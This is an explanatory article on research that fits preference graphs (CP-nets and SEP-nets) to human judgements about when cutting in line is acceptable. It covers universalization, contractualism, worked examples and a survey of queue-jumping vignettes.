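# Teaching machines when to make exceptions: preference graphs fitted to human judgements about queues and fairness

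## Why a machine needs to know when a queue rule may be broken

Most queues are first come, first served, meaning that staff serve people in the order in which they arrive. Almost everyone can state this rule and think of occasions when ignoring it would be fine. Since about 2020, a group of psychologists and computer scientists has been collecting people's opinions about those occasions and putting them into a form that a computer can use. They show people vignettes, which are short written stories, and ask for acceptability judgements, which are answers to whether an act such as cutting in line is OK in the case described. From the answers they build a preference graph, a network whose nodes are features of a choice and whose arrows show which features affect other evaluations or preferences. They hope that a robot or a software agent could use such a graph to anticipate which exceptions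 people will accept.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, introduce the problem with a deli at lunchtime, where the delay to others isn't enough to determine who may skip the line. A diner has queued, ordered soup and sat down when their spoon falls on the floor. They can probably go straight to the cashier for a clean one, or for a glass of tap water. They probably can't do the same for a soda, even though it might hold up the line no longer than the water does. Yet someone helping a cyclist who has just fallen off outside can probably buy a bottle of water without waiting.

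Those verdicts are the researchers' own intuitions, but survey answers vary just as widely. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples with 86 responses each. When a diabetic customer urgently needed sugar, 88% said it was OK to order without waiting. When a traveller's flight left in three hours, 5% said it was OK to skip to the front. A machine that always enforces "no cutting" would treat the traveller correctly but make a serious mistake with the diabetic customer.

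### Two ways for a fixed rule to fail

A fixed constraint can forbid something harmless or permit something it ought to stop. The standard example is a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Read literally, the sign keeps out ambulances and motorised wheelchairs but lets in drones, which are not quite vehicles but can be just as dangerous and disruptive. Hart thought the text of a rule was enough to settle most cases, while Fuller thought nobody could tell what a rule covered without looking at its purpose.

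Ordinary people seem to use both a rule's wording and its purpose to judge whether it has been broken. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes a study in which participants compared pairs of possible vehicles. Some chose the better example of a vehicle, others the worse violation of a sign banning vehicles from a park, and others the bigger nuisance in a park. The rule's wording and the intention behind it both influenced the judgements of violation. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida also found that both mattered in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, but that the text mattered more. So a machine that ignored the wording and reasoned only from purposes would also misread people.

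Writing exceptions into a rule soon stops working, because there are too many situations to cover. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off between precision and breadth with an office example. A rule could require staff to buy the more expensive printer paper with faster shipping if a client demands print-outs by Tuesday, but it wouldn't help if the deadline were different or the office had run out of something else. "Maximize profits" always applies, but it doesn't settle which paper to buy. Useful rules fall between these extremes. They forbid most of the conduct they should, along with a tolerable amount of harmless conduct, because a rule short enough to remember and apply will get some cases wrong.

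### Writing the rule and learning it

Engineers commonly give a machine a constraint either "top-down", by writing a rule such as that a self-driving car must never strike a human, or "bottom-up", by supplying examples of correct decisions and letting a learning program find the pattern. Awad and colleagues argue that both methods will struggle with exceptions. A written rule fails when it is too general for an unusual case, and so does a learned pattern when the case differs sharply from every training example. Good exceptions often differ in this way; for example, a thousand recordings of ordinary lunch queues may not include anyone dropping a spoon.

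Larger collections of examples do not obviously solve this problem. By 2022 researchers had trained language models on up to 1.7 million moral judgements. Jin and colleagues put the models' usual test scores at about 70 to 85%, but expected them to do worse on kinds of cases not in their training data. To test this, they assembled 148 vignettes that vary the circumstances around three rules. One was an invented ban on cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp, for which there was no precedent to learn from.

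The case against learning from examples now looks weaker. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) reports that language models stuck to written policies where people would have made exceptions, but that a little further training changed this. Fifty examples were enough for OpenAI's models if the examples included people's explanations as well as their yes-or-no answers. The explanations may have helped because they identify the feature that decided the case, which a bare "yes" leaves out. But Google's Gemini models improved with 303 examples whether or not these included explanations, which is a reason to be cautious about this interpretation.

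### Rules, outcomes and agreement

Psychologists have borrowed three explanations from moral philosophy for how people find the feature that determines whether a rule may be broken.

Rule-based reasoning, associated with deontology in philosophy, checks whether an act belongs to a forbidden type. A cashier who reasons only this way sends the diner with the dropped spoon to the back, because asking for things out of turn is cutting. Outcome-based reasoning, associated with consequentialism, adds up good and bad effects. The diabetic customer gains a great deal and a few other people lose a minute each, so the customer goes first. Agreement-based reasoning, associated with contractualism, looks for arrangements that everyone affected would accept. People queuing for a bathroom would let a cleaner in ahead of them because they are about to use it themselves.

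Outcomes and agreement often favour the same act, so it helps to see a case where they come apart. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, imagine dividing ten tokens between two people. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would get nothing and has no reason to agree. A widely used model of bargaining, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the split that maximises the product of the two gains. If the first person takes x tokens, that product is

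x × 2(10 − x)

which is highest at x = 5. Each person gets five tokens, the total falls to $15, and both are better off than with no deal. The queue equivalent of the $20 split would be to let whoever hates waiting most go first every time.

Two versions of agreement-based reasoning come up repeatedly in work on queues. Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The words "felt free" matter, as Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, explain. If everyone actually became a dentist, society would collapse, but that does not make dentistry wrong. Everyone is already free to become a dentist and few people want to. What counts is the number of interested parties, those who would do the thing if they felt at liberty to. Suppose a fishery can survive seven people using a powerful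 new hook. If three are interested, any of them may use it. If ten are interested, it is wrong for even one to start, although one hook by itself harms nobody. The paper turns this into a formula for the probability that a person judges the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here U(0) is how well things go overall if nobody does it, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested parties do. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when the two are equal.

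This may explain why people judge the spoon and the soda differently in the deli. Few diners drop a spoon on a given day, but a great many would like to skip the queue for another drink. Tap water fits less well, because plenty of people want a refill. People may also be unable to carry out the full exercise. *How do People Universalize?* points out that fully imagining a world without queue discipline is extremely complex, since each person in it plans while anticipating everyone else's moves. People presumably take shortcuts, which may affect their answers.

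Virtual bargaining means judging an act by asking what the people affected would agree to if they negotiated. It concerns what those particular people want, whereas universalization concerns everyone who might be in the same position. Levine, Chater and colleagues give the example of a hungry worker who knows that a colleague keeps granola bars in her desk and asks himself whether she would let him take one. Doctors who operate on an unconscious crash victim similarly presume that the patient would consent. In the bathroom queue, the people in front of someone who is about to vomit would surely let that person go first. But, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge, someone with no better option may agree to terrible terms, and many people think such a bargain is wrong even though both sides accepted it.

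### Fast rules and slow exceptions

A person in a deli does not think through all of this for every customer. The most influential account of how the mind divides the work is dual-process theory, which Le Pargneux (2025) summarises in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*. One process, often called System 1, is fast, automatic and largely emotional, and produces rule-like verdicts. The other, System 2, is slow and effortful and weighs consequences. In the usual account, the two compete.

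Awad and colleagues propose a change in which System 1 still supplies the rule, so the cashier's first reaction to any request from outside the line is "back of the line". System 2 then works out when to override that reaction, and can consider agreement as well as outcomes. The cashier might estimate how long it takes to fetch a spoon, or wonder what lunchtime would be like if everyone who dropped one walked up to the till.

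Slow thinking costs effort, so something has to determine when it is worth starting. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, write the choice as an optimisation. Let m be a method of deciding, such as applying a rule or simulating a negotiation, and let x be the arrangement that the method yields. The machine should pick the m that maximises

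E[ Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x) − C(m, x) ]

that is, the expected product of what each of the N affected people gains, minus the cost of using the method. For an ordinary customer who wants a sandwich, the rule gives nearly the right answer for free. The costly method pays for itself when the case is odd or the stakes are high.

The same paper tried this on four language models, using 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones in which everyone would benefit if the machine broke a common rule. Models told to think in terms of rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain answered nearly perfectly on both, but their outputs were much longer. Models told to choose a method first kept most of that accuracy with outputs of intermediate length. The near-perfect score deserves some suspicion because the researchers set the correct answers by working out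 what an ideal negotiation would produce, so a model that simulates a negotiation ought to match them. The way they set the answers also partly explains why following rules failed on the hard cases.

The evidence that slow thinking produces the exceptions in people is mixed. Awad and colleagues say only that universalization is "likely" to be a System 2 process and that this needs more testing. The study by Struchiner and colleagues suggests the opposite. The purpose of a rule affected participants' judgements when conditions favoured a spontaneous answer, and conditions that encouraged analysis brought people closer to the literal text. If that applied to queues, a cashier who stopped to think would be more likely to refuse the spoon. It may not apply, because Struchiner's team asked whether someone had broken a rule, and a person can consistently believe that an ambulance breaks the park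 rule and should drive in anyway. Exceptions can also become habits. A cashier who has handed out spoons for years no longer deliberates about it, and a theory that assigns rules to fast thinking and exceptions to slow thinking has to allow for that.

### Fitting a rule to survey answers

Calibration, in this field, means setting a model's structure or numbers so that its outputs match human judgements. In the universalization formula, let d = U(0) − U(n) be the loss from universalizing. Suppose respondents rate d at 0 for the diabetic customer and 25 for the traveller with three hours to spare (these ratings are invented). In the survey, 88% said yes to the first and 5% to the second. Matching the first share requires β to be about −2.03, and matching the second as well requires τ to be about 0.20. The formula can then predict responses to a vignette that nobody has judged. If d is 10, it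 predicts that about half of respondents will say yes. Before fitting these numbers, somebody has to choose the structure, such as including d but not the cutter's own benefit, and that choice can also come from data.

A model fitted in this way might serve three aims. The first is to predict people's judgements, which only requires the model to match their answers. A list of vignettes with the majority answer beside each would predict the answers to those vignettes very well but explain nothing. The second aim is to explain the judgements, so the quantities in the model must correspond to what people actually consider. If people let diners who drop a spoon skip the queue because few diners do so, then respondents should be less tolerant when the story is set in a deli with slippery spoons, where it happens all day. A model can predict judgements well for years without anyone testing its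 explanation in this way.

The third aim is to decide what a machine should do, which fitting a model to people's judgements can't settle without a further premise about why their approval should count. Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, as opposed to what is right. Ten of the 86 people who judged the diabetic customer's case would have made that customer wait. Even if a model reproduces that split exactly, whoever programs the machine at the till still has to choose whom it serves next. Awad and colleagues built the SEP-net (scenario-evaluation-preference network) to represent such judgements. It is a preference graph with separate nodes for the facts of a case, a person's estimates of its effects and the resulting judgement.

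## How a preference graph represents a judgement

The SEP-net extends the CP-net (conditional preference network), a preference graph introduced in 1999. Its inventors wanted to record what a person prefers without asking that person to rank every possible option. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) builds on the fact that most everyday preferences carry an unspoken "other things equal". It quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant only that it was better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price. A CP-net combines such statements so that a computer can work out what follows from them.

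### Tables, flips and chains

Each node of a CP-net is a variable with a few possible values, such as a soup that is either fish or vegetable. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second, so the person's preference about the second can depend on the value of the first. Each variable has a conditional preference table that ranks its values for each combination of its parents' values, other things being equal.

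Boutilier and colleagues' smallest example is a dinner with two variables. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. They like white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is a parent of wine. An outcome is a complete dinner, with one value for every variable, and there are four possible dinners. Comparing them requires worsening flips. A worsening flip changes a single variable to a value that the person likes less, according to the row of the table that applies, and leaves everything else alone. One outcome dominates another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. Here one chain runs through all four dinners:

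fish soup, white wine → fish soup, red wine → vegetable soup, red wine → vegetable soup, white wine

The diner never compared fish soup with the wrong wine to vegetable soup with the right wine, but the chain of preferences ranks the fish soup higher. The diner prefers fish soup whichever wine is served, so fish soup with red ranks above vegetable soup with red. A preference about a parent therefore takes priority over a preference about its child, although nobody asked the diner which mattered more. Boutilier and colleagues found this somewhat surprising.

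If no chain connects two outcomes in either direction, they are incomparable, and the person's statements don't determine which is better. This differs from indifference, where the person has compared the two and finds them equally good.

The graph can be far smaller than the outcome order it implies. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce 1,048,576 outcomes, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables contain at most 160 rows in total. This compactness makes some questions easy to answer and others very hard.

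Finding the best outcome is easy if the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A program gives each variable without parents its preferred value, then follows the arrows and gives each child the value that its table ranks highest. This "forward sweep" takes one step per variable. It also works when some values are already fixed. If the kitchen has run out of fish soup, the program sets the soup to vegetable and the sweep returns red wine.

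Testing whether one outcome dominates another is harder, because the program has to find a chain of improving flips, and some of those flips can lead to a dead end. Boutilier and colleagues describe someone who prefers a black jacket and black trousers to white ones, and who wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose the program has to check whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt beat a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. If it starts from the worse outfit and changes the trousers to black, it can't reach the better one, because no improving flip turns the trousers white again. Changing the jacket first works, because the jacket and trousers then differ and changing the shirt to white is an improvement.

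This search takes time proportional to the square of the number of variables when each variable has two values and the arrows form a tree. Slightly more complex graphs make the problem NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponentially long searches in the worst case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that dominance is PSPACE-complete for graphs that may contain loops, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. Loops can also make an outcome rank above itself, and checking for that is equally hard.

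### John's place in the queue

Awad and colleagues use a CP-net to represent one man's attitude to people who cut in line. John is first in the queue at airport security when a traveller asks to go ahead of him because her flight leaves very soon. John never wants to let anyone cut at an airport, for security reasons. Elsewhere he is happy to let someone in if he is on time, but not if he is late. The net's three variables are where John is, whether he is on time, and whether he allows the person to cut. The first two are parents of the third, whose table has four rows.

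| Where John is | His schedule | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| At the airport | On time | Refuse rather than allow |
| At the airport | Late | Refuse rather than allow |
| Elsewhere | On time | Allow rather than refuse |
| Elsewhere | Late | Refuse rather than allow |

John also prefers being on time to being late, wherever he is. He has stated no preference between being at the airport and being elsewhere, so the table for that variable is empty.

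Away from the airport, the best outcome is that John is on time and allows the person to cut. Refusing is worse, because he is happy to let people in when he is on time. Being late and refusing is worse again, because he dislikes being late. If he is late and allows it, he has also given up time that he didn't want to give, so that comes last. The result is a single chain:

on time, allow → on time, refuse → late, refuse → late, allow

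At the airport, the best outcome is that John is on time and refuses to let the person cut. Flipping either variable makes the outcome worse, and flipping both gives the worst outcome, in which he is late and allows it. No chain of worsening flips connects the two middle outcomes, "on time, allow" and "late, refuse", because moving between them takes one flip that improves the outcome and one that worsens it. John has never said whether he minds lateness more than queue-jumping at a checkpoint, so the net leaves the pair unranked.

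The same two outcomes can be ranked away from the airport, because John's decision then depends on whether he is on time, and schedule, as the parent, takes priority over decision. At the airport he refuses whether or not he is on time, so the arrow from schedule to decision has no effect and schedule loses its priority. A person who reads the graph without its tables could easily miss this.

Nothing connects the airport outcomes to the others, because moving John from one place to another is neither an improvement nor a worsening. The main text of Awad and colleagues' article treats the two places as incomparable, which avoids a contradiction. A caption in the article instead describes John as indifferent between them, which would make the net contradict itself. Suppose John is on time. He prefers refusing to allowing at the airport, but prefers allowing to refusing elsewhere. If he were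 indifferent about location, allowing would be equally good in both places, and so would refusing. Allowing at the airport would then be better than refusing there, which contradicts his preference at the airport. Boutilier and colleagues give a two-variable example of the same problem.

Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, distinguish two kinds of incomparability, and both occur here. John's two middle outcomes at the airport are "weakly" incomparable because they belong to the same connected part of the order, and one more statement from him would rank them. An airport outcome and a deli outcome are "strongly" incomparable because they lie in separate parts, and he has expressed no preference about the feature that separates them.

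Calegari and colleagues use indifference and incomparability to distinguish what a law permits from what it doesn't address. In their example, a town has a rule that residents may keep a cat or not, but no rule about bobcats. They represent the cat rule as indifference and the lack of a rule about bobcats as incomparability. The same distinction matters for queues, because a programmer who treats an empty preference table as permission will confuse a deli that has never mentioned water with one that has told its staff to let people fetch it.

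### Separating facts from choices

When someone asks John for his place in the queue, he is already either on time or late, and he can only allow or refuse. Yet 7 of the 11 pairs of outcomes that the CP-net ranks compare an outcome where he is on time with one where he is late. The net therefore treats his preference about being on time as part of the decision. The unranked pair at the airport is also a comparison between being on time and being late, so leaving it unranked never affects what he does.

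Awad and colleagues object that a CP-net has only one kind of variable, with no place for context or for the estimates a person makes before deciding. The objection about context is a little overstated. A program can already give the forward sweep the facts that John is late and at a deli, and the sweep will return "refuse". Estimates are a bigger problem. How long the traveller would hold up the line depends on the facts and may affect John's answer, but his estimate of it is a judgement about what is true, not a preference.

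The SEP-net therefore divides its variables into three sets that don't overlap.

| Kind of variable | Example from a deli | What it may depend on | What is attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The person's reason for cutting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evaluation | Effect on the last person in line | Scenario and other evaluation variables | Evaluation functions |
| Preference | Whether to let the person in | Any kind of variable | A conditional preference table |

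An evaluation function turns a raw estimate into a number between 0 and 1. In Awad and colleagues' notation, it is

ef_u(j) ∈ [0, 1]

where u stands for the values of the variable's parents and j for the raw estimate, such as a rating from −50 ("a lot worse off") to +50 ("a lot better off"). The same rating can produce a different number in a different scenario, because u selects the function.

The net ranks one outcome above another only if three conditions hold. Both outcomes must share the same scenario. Both must give every evaluation variable the number that its function produces. And the preference tables must rank the first outcome's choice above the second's in the rows that match the scenario and these estimates. The second condition rules out outcomes based on wishful thinking. If John expects the traveller to take ten minutes, he can't rank an outcome in which she is let in and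 takes no time.

Finding the best outcome takes three steps:

1. Choose the scenario.
2. Set each evaluation variable to its estimated value for that scenario.
3. Give each preference variable the value that its table ranks highest.

This example uses invented numbers and a single evaluation variable, universalization, to compare the diner who dropped a spoon with the diner who wants a soda. The raw estimate is a rating of how customers would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line. The function rescales the rating j to (j + 50)/100, and the preference table favours allowing the cut at 0.4 or above. A respondent who rates the spoon at −5 gets 0.45, so the net returns "allow". The same respondent rates the soda at −40 and gets 0.10, so the net returns "refuse". Another respondent, who thinks that spoon-droppers would cause chaos, rates the spoon at −30 and gets 0.20, so the net returns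 "refuse". The two respondents share a graph and a preference table and disagree only about what would happen if everyone cut in line, which a list of their verdicts wouldn't reveal.

The example also shows two gaps in the definition. First, a conditional preference table needs a row for every combination of its parents' values, but a number between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many values, so somebody has to add cut-offs, such as the 0.4 here. SEP-Table and SEP-SVM, the versions that Awad and colleagues fitted to survey data, avoid this problem because each function returns a yes or a no. Second, the definition doesn't say where the ratings come from. Survey respondents supply their own, but a machine dealing with a new customer would have to predict the ratings or ask for them.

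### Two routes to a verdict

The arrows also represent two kinds of thinking. An arrow directly from a scenario variable to a preference variable stands for System 1, in which the person judges the situation without working anything out. A path through an evaluation variable stands for System 2, in which the person first estimates the consequences. One net can contain both routes. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, had already connected the two kinds of thinking with preferences and ethical priorities in AI.

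An arrow shows that one thing depends on another, but not how quickly or carefully somebody thought. John's airport rule would be a direct arrow in an SEP-net, so it would count as a snap judgement. Yet his reason for the rule is security, which is a concern about consequences. If we added an evaluation variable for security risk between the airport and the refusal, the net would give the same verdict in every case, but John's judgement would now count as slow thinking. In a graph drawn from survey answers, a direct arrow might likewise mean that people were applying a rule, or that they were estimating something the survey didn't ask about. Telling these apart would take other evidence, such as how long people took to answer or what they did under time pressure.

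The three-step procedure doesn't save any computation either. An SEP-net sets all its evaluation variables before it uses the preference table, even for an ordinary customer ordering an ordinary sandwich. The definition doesn't specify when a machine should apply the rule alone and when it should go on to estimate, so a designer who wants to save computation this way has to specify that.

### When the graph is only a table

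John's problem is very small as an SEP-net. His location and schedule are scenario variables, and his only preference variable is whether to allow the cut. The eight outcomes form four separate pairs, one per scenario, each containing "allow" and "refuse". The four-row table above gives the ranking in every pair.

The same reduction works for any SEP-net with a single yes-or-no preference variable. Awad and colleagues' queue model is of this type, because its only preference variable is whether it is acceptable to cut. Once the scenario and the estimates are fixed, only two outcomes remain, and one is preferred to the other. The net therefore works as a yes-or-no classifier, which takes facts and estimates and returns "allow" or "refuse". Within a scenario, no chain is longer than one flip and the two outcomes can always be compared. Testing dominance, which requires a lot of computation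 in general, takes a single table lookup, and most of the theory of CP-nets is not needed.

The graph can still be smaller than a bare list of cases and verdicts, and easier to inspect for mistakes. Ten yes-or-no facts would need a list of 1,024 rows. If the verdict depends on three yes-or-no estimates and each of these depends on three of the facts, four tables of eight rows are enough. Each missing arrow is also a testable claim. If no arrow runs from location to the effect on the first person in line, moving the story from a deli to an airport shouldn't change how people rate that effect. Someone who thinks a machine is too harsh on spoon-droppers can find out whether the fault lies in an estimate or in the table that uses it, and correct only that part. Awad and colleagues mention the British research council EPSRC, whose principles of robotics call for this kind of transparency. How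 transparent the graph is depends on its evaluation functions, because people can easily follow a rescaled rating but not a statistical classifier inside a node.

The fuller ordering would start to matter if a machine had more than one thing to decide. Imagine a robot at the deli till that decides whether to serve someone out of turn and also whether to ask the people in line first. Suppose its designers think it is better to serve the diner with the dropped spoon than to send them back, and that the robot should ask if it is going to serve them but not otherwise. The chain is then:

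serve, ask → serve, don't ask → send back, don't ask → send back, ask

If the deli is too loud for anyone to hear the question, the robot needs to know the second-best outcome, which is to hand over the spoon without asking. It couldn't learn this from a yes-or-no verdict on cutting in line.

Many people would reject this second-best, because they think cutting is fine only with permission. Their view is hard to represent in a CP-net, because the arrows would have to run both ways. Whether they want the diner served depends on whether the robot has asked, and whether they want it to ask depends on whether it intends to serve. Goldsmith and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a diner wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. These preferences are consistent, yet no acyclic CP-net produces them. A forward sweep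 has nowhere to start, because each variable depends on the other.

Rules about what to do after a breach also need more than one preference variable. In an example from Calegari and colleagues, a town forbids dogs, but anyone who keeps one anyway must put up a fence, and anyone without a dog should have no fence. A CP-net ranks the four possible houses from best to worst: no dog and no fence, a fence without a dog, a dog with a fence, and a dog without a fence. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, only separates ideal situations from the rest, so it can't represent the fenced dog as better than the unfenced one. In a queue, people might similarly think that someone who has wrongly pushed in should at least be quick, but a machine that only sorts acts into acceptable and unacceptable can't advise someone who has already done the wrong thing.

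### Measuring the distance between preferences and ethics

Before the SEP-net, some of the same researchers had used CP-nets to represent ethics and preferences separately. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, argued that decisions people and machines make together should fit human moral values as well as achieve the goal. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe a method with two CP-nets, one for a person's preferences and one for the ethical priorities that should limit them. A program measures the distance between the two CP-nets. If the distance is below a threshold, the program follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it goes through the person's outcomes in order of preference until it reaches an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold.

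Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define the distance by comparing the two outcome orders pair by pair. A pair adds 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways, and nothing if they agree or both leave it unranked. If only one net ranks the pair, it adds a penalty p, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1. Dividing by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks gives a result between 0 and 1:

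distance = (opposed pairs + p × pairs ranked by one net only) / (pairs ranked by at least one net)

Suppose John works at a deli where the owner wants staff to be punctual and never to let anyone cut. The owner's order is like John's order at the airport, with the same unranked pair in the middle. John and the owner rank one pair in opposite ways, because when John is on time he would rather allow a cut than refuse. John also ranks "on time, allow" against "late, refuse", but the owner does not. With p at 0.5, the distance is (1 + 0.5) / 6, or 0.25.

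That figure understates the disagreement. John and the owner would act differently whenever John is on time, which is half the situations the net describes. The figure is low because four of the six pairs compare being on time with being late, and the two men mostly agree that being on time is better. A threshold of 0.3 would let John follow his own preferences and break the owner's rule whenever he was on time.

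The exact distance is also slow to compute. Loreggia and colleagues show that even deciding whether it is zero can't be done quickly in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They offer two faster approximations, one of which works as if each order had first been turned into a complete ranking. For John and the owner, this adds a ranking for the pair the owner left unranked. That ranking happens to agree with John's, so the distance falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. In their experiments, the average error was never more than 10%. *CPMetric* (2018) instead trained a neural network to estimate the distance.

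Loreggia (2018) reports in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* that conforming to the ethical net did not significantly reduce how well decisions served people's preferences. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ethical net contains the right priorities, and Rossi and Mattei list who should choose those priorities as an unsolved problem. The method also doesn't discover exceptions. If the ethical net contains "never let anyone cut" and nothing about medical emergencies, the diabetic customer's request counts as a deviation from ethics. An SEP-net could let that customer through without a special entry if its evaluation variables captured the urgency and its preference table gave that urgency enough weight.

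Awad and colleagues suggest extending these distances to SEP-nets, so that a designer could notice when a person or a machine departs from a society's norms. For nets with one yes-or-no preference variable and fixed estimates, each scenario would contribute a single pair, so the distance would be the share of scenarios in which the two nets give different verdicts. John and the deli owner would be 0.5 apart, which is closer to what a customer would notice. This measure still gives every scenario the same weight, so a disagreement about something that happens once a year would count as much as one about something that happens every lunchtime.

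## What a survey found about cutting in line

To find out what an SEP-net of queue-jumping should contain, Awad and colleagues ran a survey in 2020 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They kept only the 301 of 407 participants who passed an attention check. The check was the last question, which appeared to be about education but included instructions to leave the boxes empty and type "I am paying attention".

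### The vignettes and the questions

The researchers assigned each respondent at random to one of three queues: a deli (12 vignettes), a single-occupancy bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In the dropped-spoon vignette, five people are waiting to order sandwiches from the only cashier. Respondents said yes or no to whether the customer who dropped the spoon could ask for a new one without waiting in line.

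The reasons for cutting differed in how long the cutter would hold up the line, how much the cutter or the people waiting would gain, and how often the situation would arise. The researchers also noted whether the cutter wanted the line's "main service", such as buying something at the deli, and whether the cutter had already waited once. Jin and colleagues, who used the same line-cutting scenarios, say the study had 403 subjects and a fourth location, a classroom.

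Respondents also answered seven evaluation questions about each vignette. In five, they rated how the cut would affect the whole line, the first person in it, someone in the middle, the last person and the cutter. In the sixth, the universalization question, they rated how people who come to the deli would fare "if everyone who was in this situation cut in line". These six ratings ran from −50 (worse off) to +50 (better off). In the seventh, they rated how likely the situation was on any given day, from 0 to 100. Half the respondents answered all the evaluation questions before giving any judgements, and the other half gave their judgements first.

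### Which exceptions people accepted

Acceptance ranged from about 19% to about 89%.

| Deli | Bathroom | Airport security |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic who urgently needs sugar: 89% | About to vomit: 86% | Flight leaves in 20 minutes: 59% |
| Used the last of the hand soap: 88% | Aide to an elderly person at the front: 85% | Has to leave the line for the bathroom: 57% |
| Technician with questions about the oven: 88% | May have left a jacket inside: 80% | Has a loudly crying baby: 56% |
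| Dropped a spoon: 85% | Needs to clean the bathroom: 78% | Left a jacket at check-in: 50% |
| Noticed there is no toilet paper: 81% | Only needs to wash their hands: 46% | Works at an airport café: 45% |
| Father of the family is already ordering: 72% | Friend of someone at the front: 27% | Flight leaves in three hours: 19% |
| Husband or wife is already ordering: 69% | Needs to use the bathroom: 25% | |
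| Wants a refill of tap water: 56% | | |
| Very hungry after a 24-hour medical fast: 31% | | |
| Has questions about a catering order: 31% | | |
| Wants another soda: 31% | | |
| Wants to order a sandwich: 21% | | |

These percentages come from an appendix in which Awad and colleagues list the average judgement for each vignette, separately for the two question orders. The averages are 0.82 and 0.75 for the ordinary sandwich order but 0.12 and 0.17 for the spoon. They must be the shares of people who refused, because the researchers' chart of acceptance shows the spoon near the top and the sandwich at the bottom. The table here therefore subtracts them from one and combines the two groups.

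The appendix also seems to include 400 people instead of 301, since the decimals in its figures fit groups of 66 and 65 for the deli, 69 and 69 for the bathroom, and 67 and 64 for the airport. The extra people probably failed the attention check. That might be why 19% accept the traveller with three hours to spare in the appendix, against 5% in the data of Jin and colleagues, since people who click without reading would raise a very low figure. But they should also have lowered the figure for the diabetic customer, which is almost the same in both sources.

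The answers mostly support the researchers' intuitions about the deli. People accept cutting in line for a spoon and reject it for a soda, but they are divided about tap water. They also readily accept cutting that helps the people waiting, as when someone has come to fix the oven or clean the bathroom. A connection to someone at the front matters a lot for an elderly person's aide, somewhat less for a husband or wife, and very little for a friend.

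If respondents had followed a flat ban on cutting, acceptance would have been low in every vignette. The researchers also considered a slightly more refined rule, which allows cutting only for people who don't want the main service. This rule would turn away the diabetic customer and let in the customer with questions about catering, and most respondents disagreed with it in both cases. It matches the majority in 13 of the 25 vignettes, while always allowing cutting would match 15. Average acceptance was 66% for cutters who didn't want the main service and 52% for those who did, so the distinction has some bearing on the answers but explains little of the variation.

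Awad and colleagues take the graded acceptance as a first hint that people aren't following a simple rule. It does show that they aren't all following the same one, but 56% acceptance of the water refill could come from two groups with simple rules, one that never allows cutting and one that allows it for anything free. To tell whether individuals reason flexibly, researchers would have to look at each person's answers across all the vignettes.

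### Four tests and the resulting graph

The researchers began with a graph in which every scenario variable affected every evaluation and every evaluation affected the judgement. They then used statistical tests to decide which arrows to keep. They tested two scenario variables, the location (three values) and the reason for cutting (25 values). For each comparison they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. They treated a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a dependency.

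| Possible dependency | Result | Arrows in the final graph |
|---|---|---|
| Location affects the evaluations | 5 of 21 comparisons fall below 0.05 | Location to the last person's welfare, the cutter's welfare and likelihood |
| Reason affects the evaluations | 28% to 59% of pairs of reasons differ, depending on the question | Reason to every evaluation except the cutter's welfare |
| Location affects the judgement | The airport differs from the deli and the bathroom | Location to judgement |
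| Evaluations affect the judgement | Differences are common, except for the cutter's welfare | Every evaluation except the cutter's welfare to judgement |

The test of location against the evaluations removed four arrows, because ratings of the whole line, the first person, the middle person and universalization didn't differ detectably between locations. The three remaining arrows are less certain than they look, because with 21 comparisons, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.0024. Only the difference in likelihood between the deli and the bathroom (p = 0.0008) meets that threshold.

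To test whether the reason for cutting matters, Awad and colleagues compared all 300 pairs of vignettes on each of the seven questions. They conclude that the reason affects every evaluation except the cutter's welfare, so they leave that arrow out of the graph. By their own standard it should be included, because in their appendix, ratings of the cutter's welfare differ in 46% of pairs, more than for any other question except likelihood. The rating for the diabetic customer differs from the ratings for all 11 other deli cutters.

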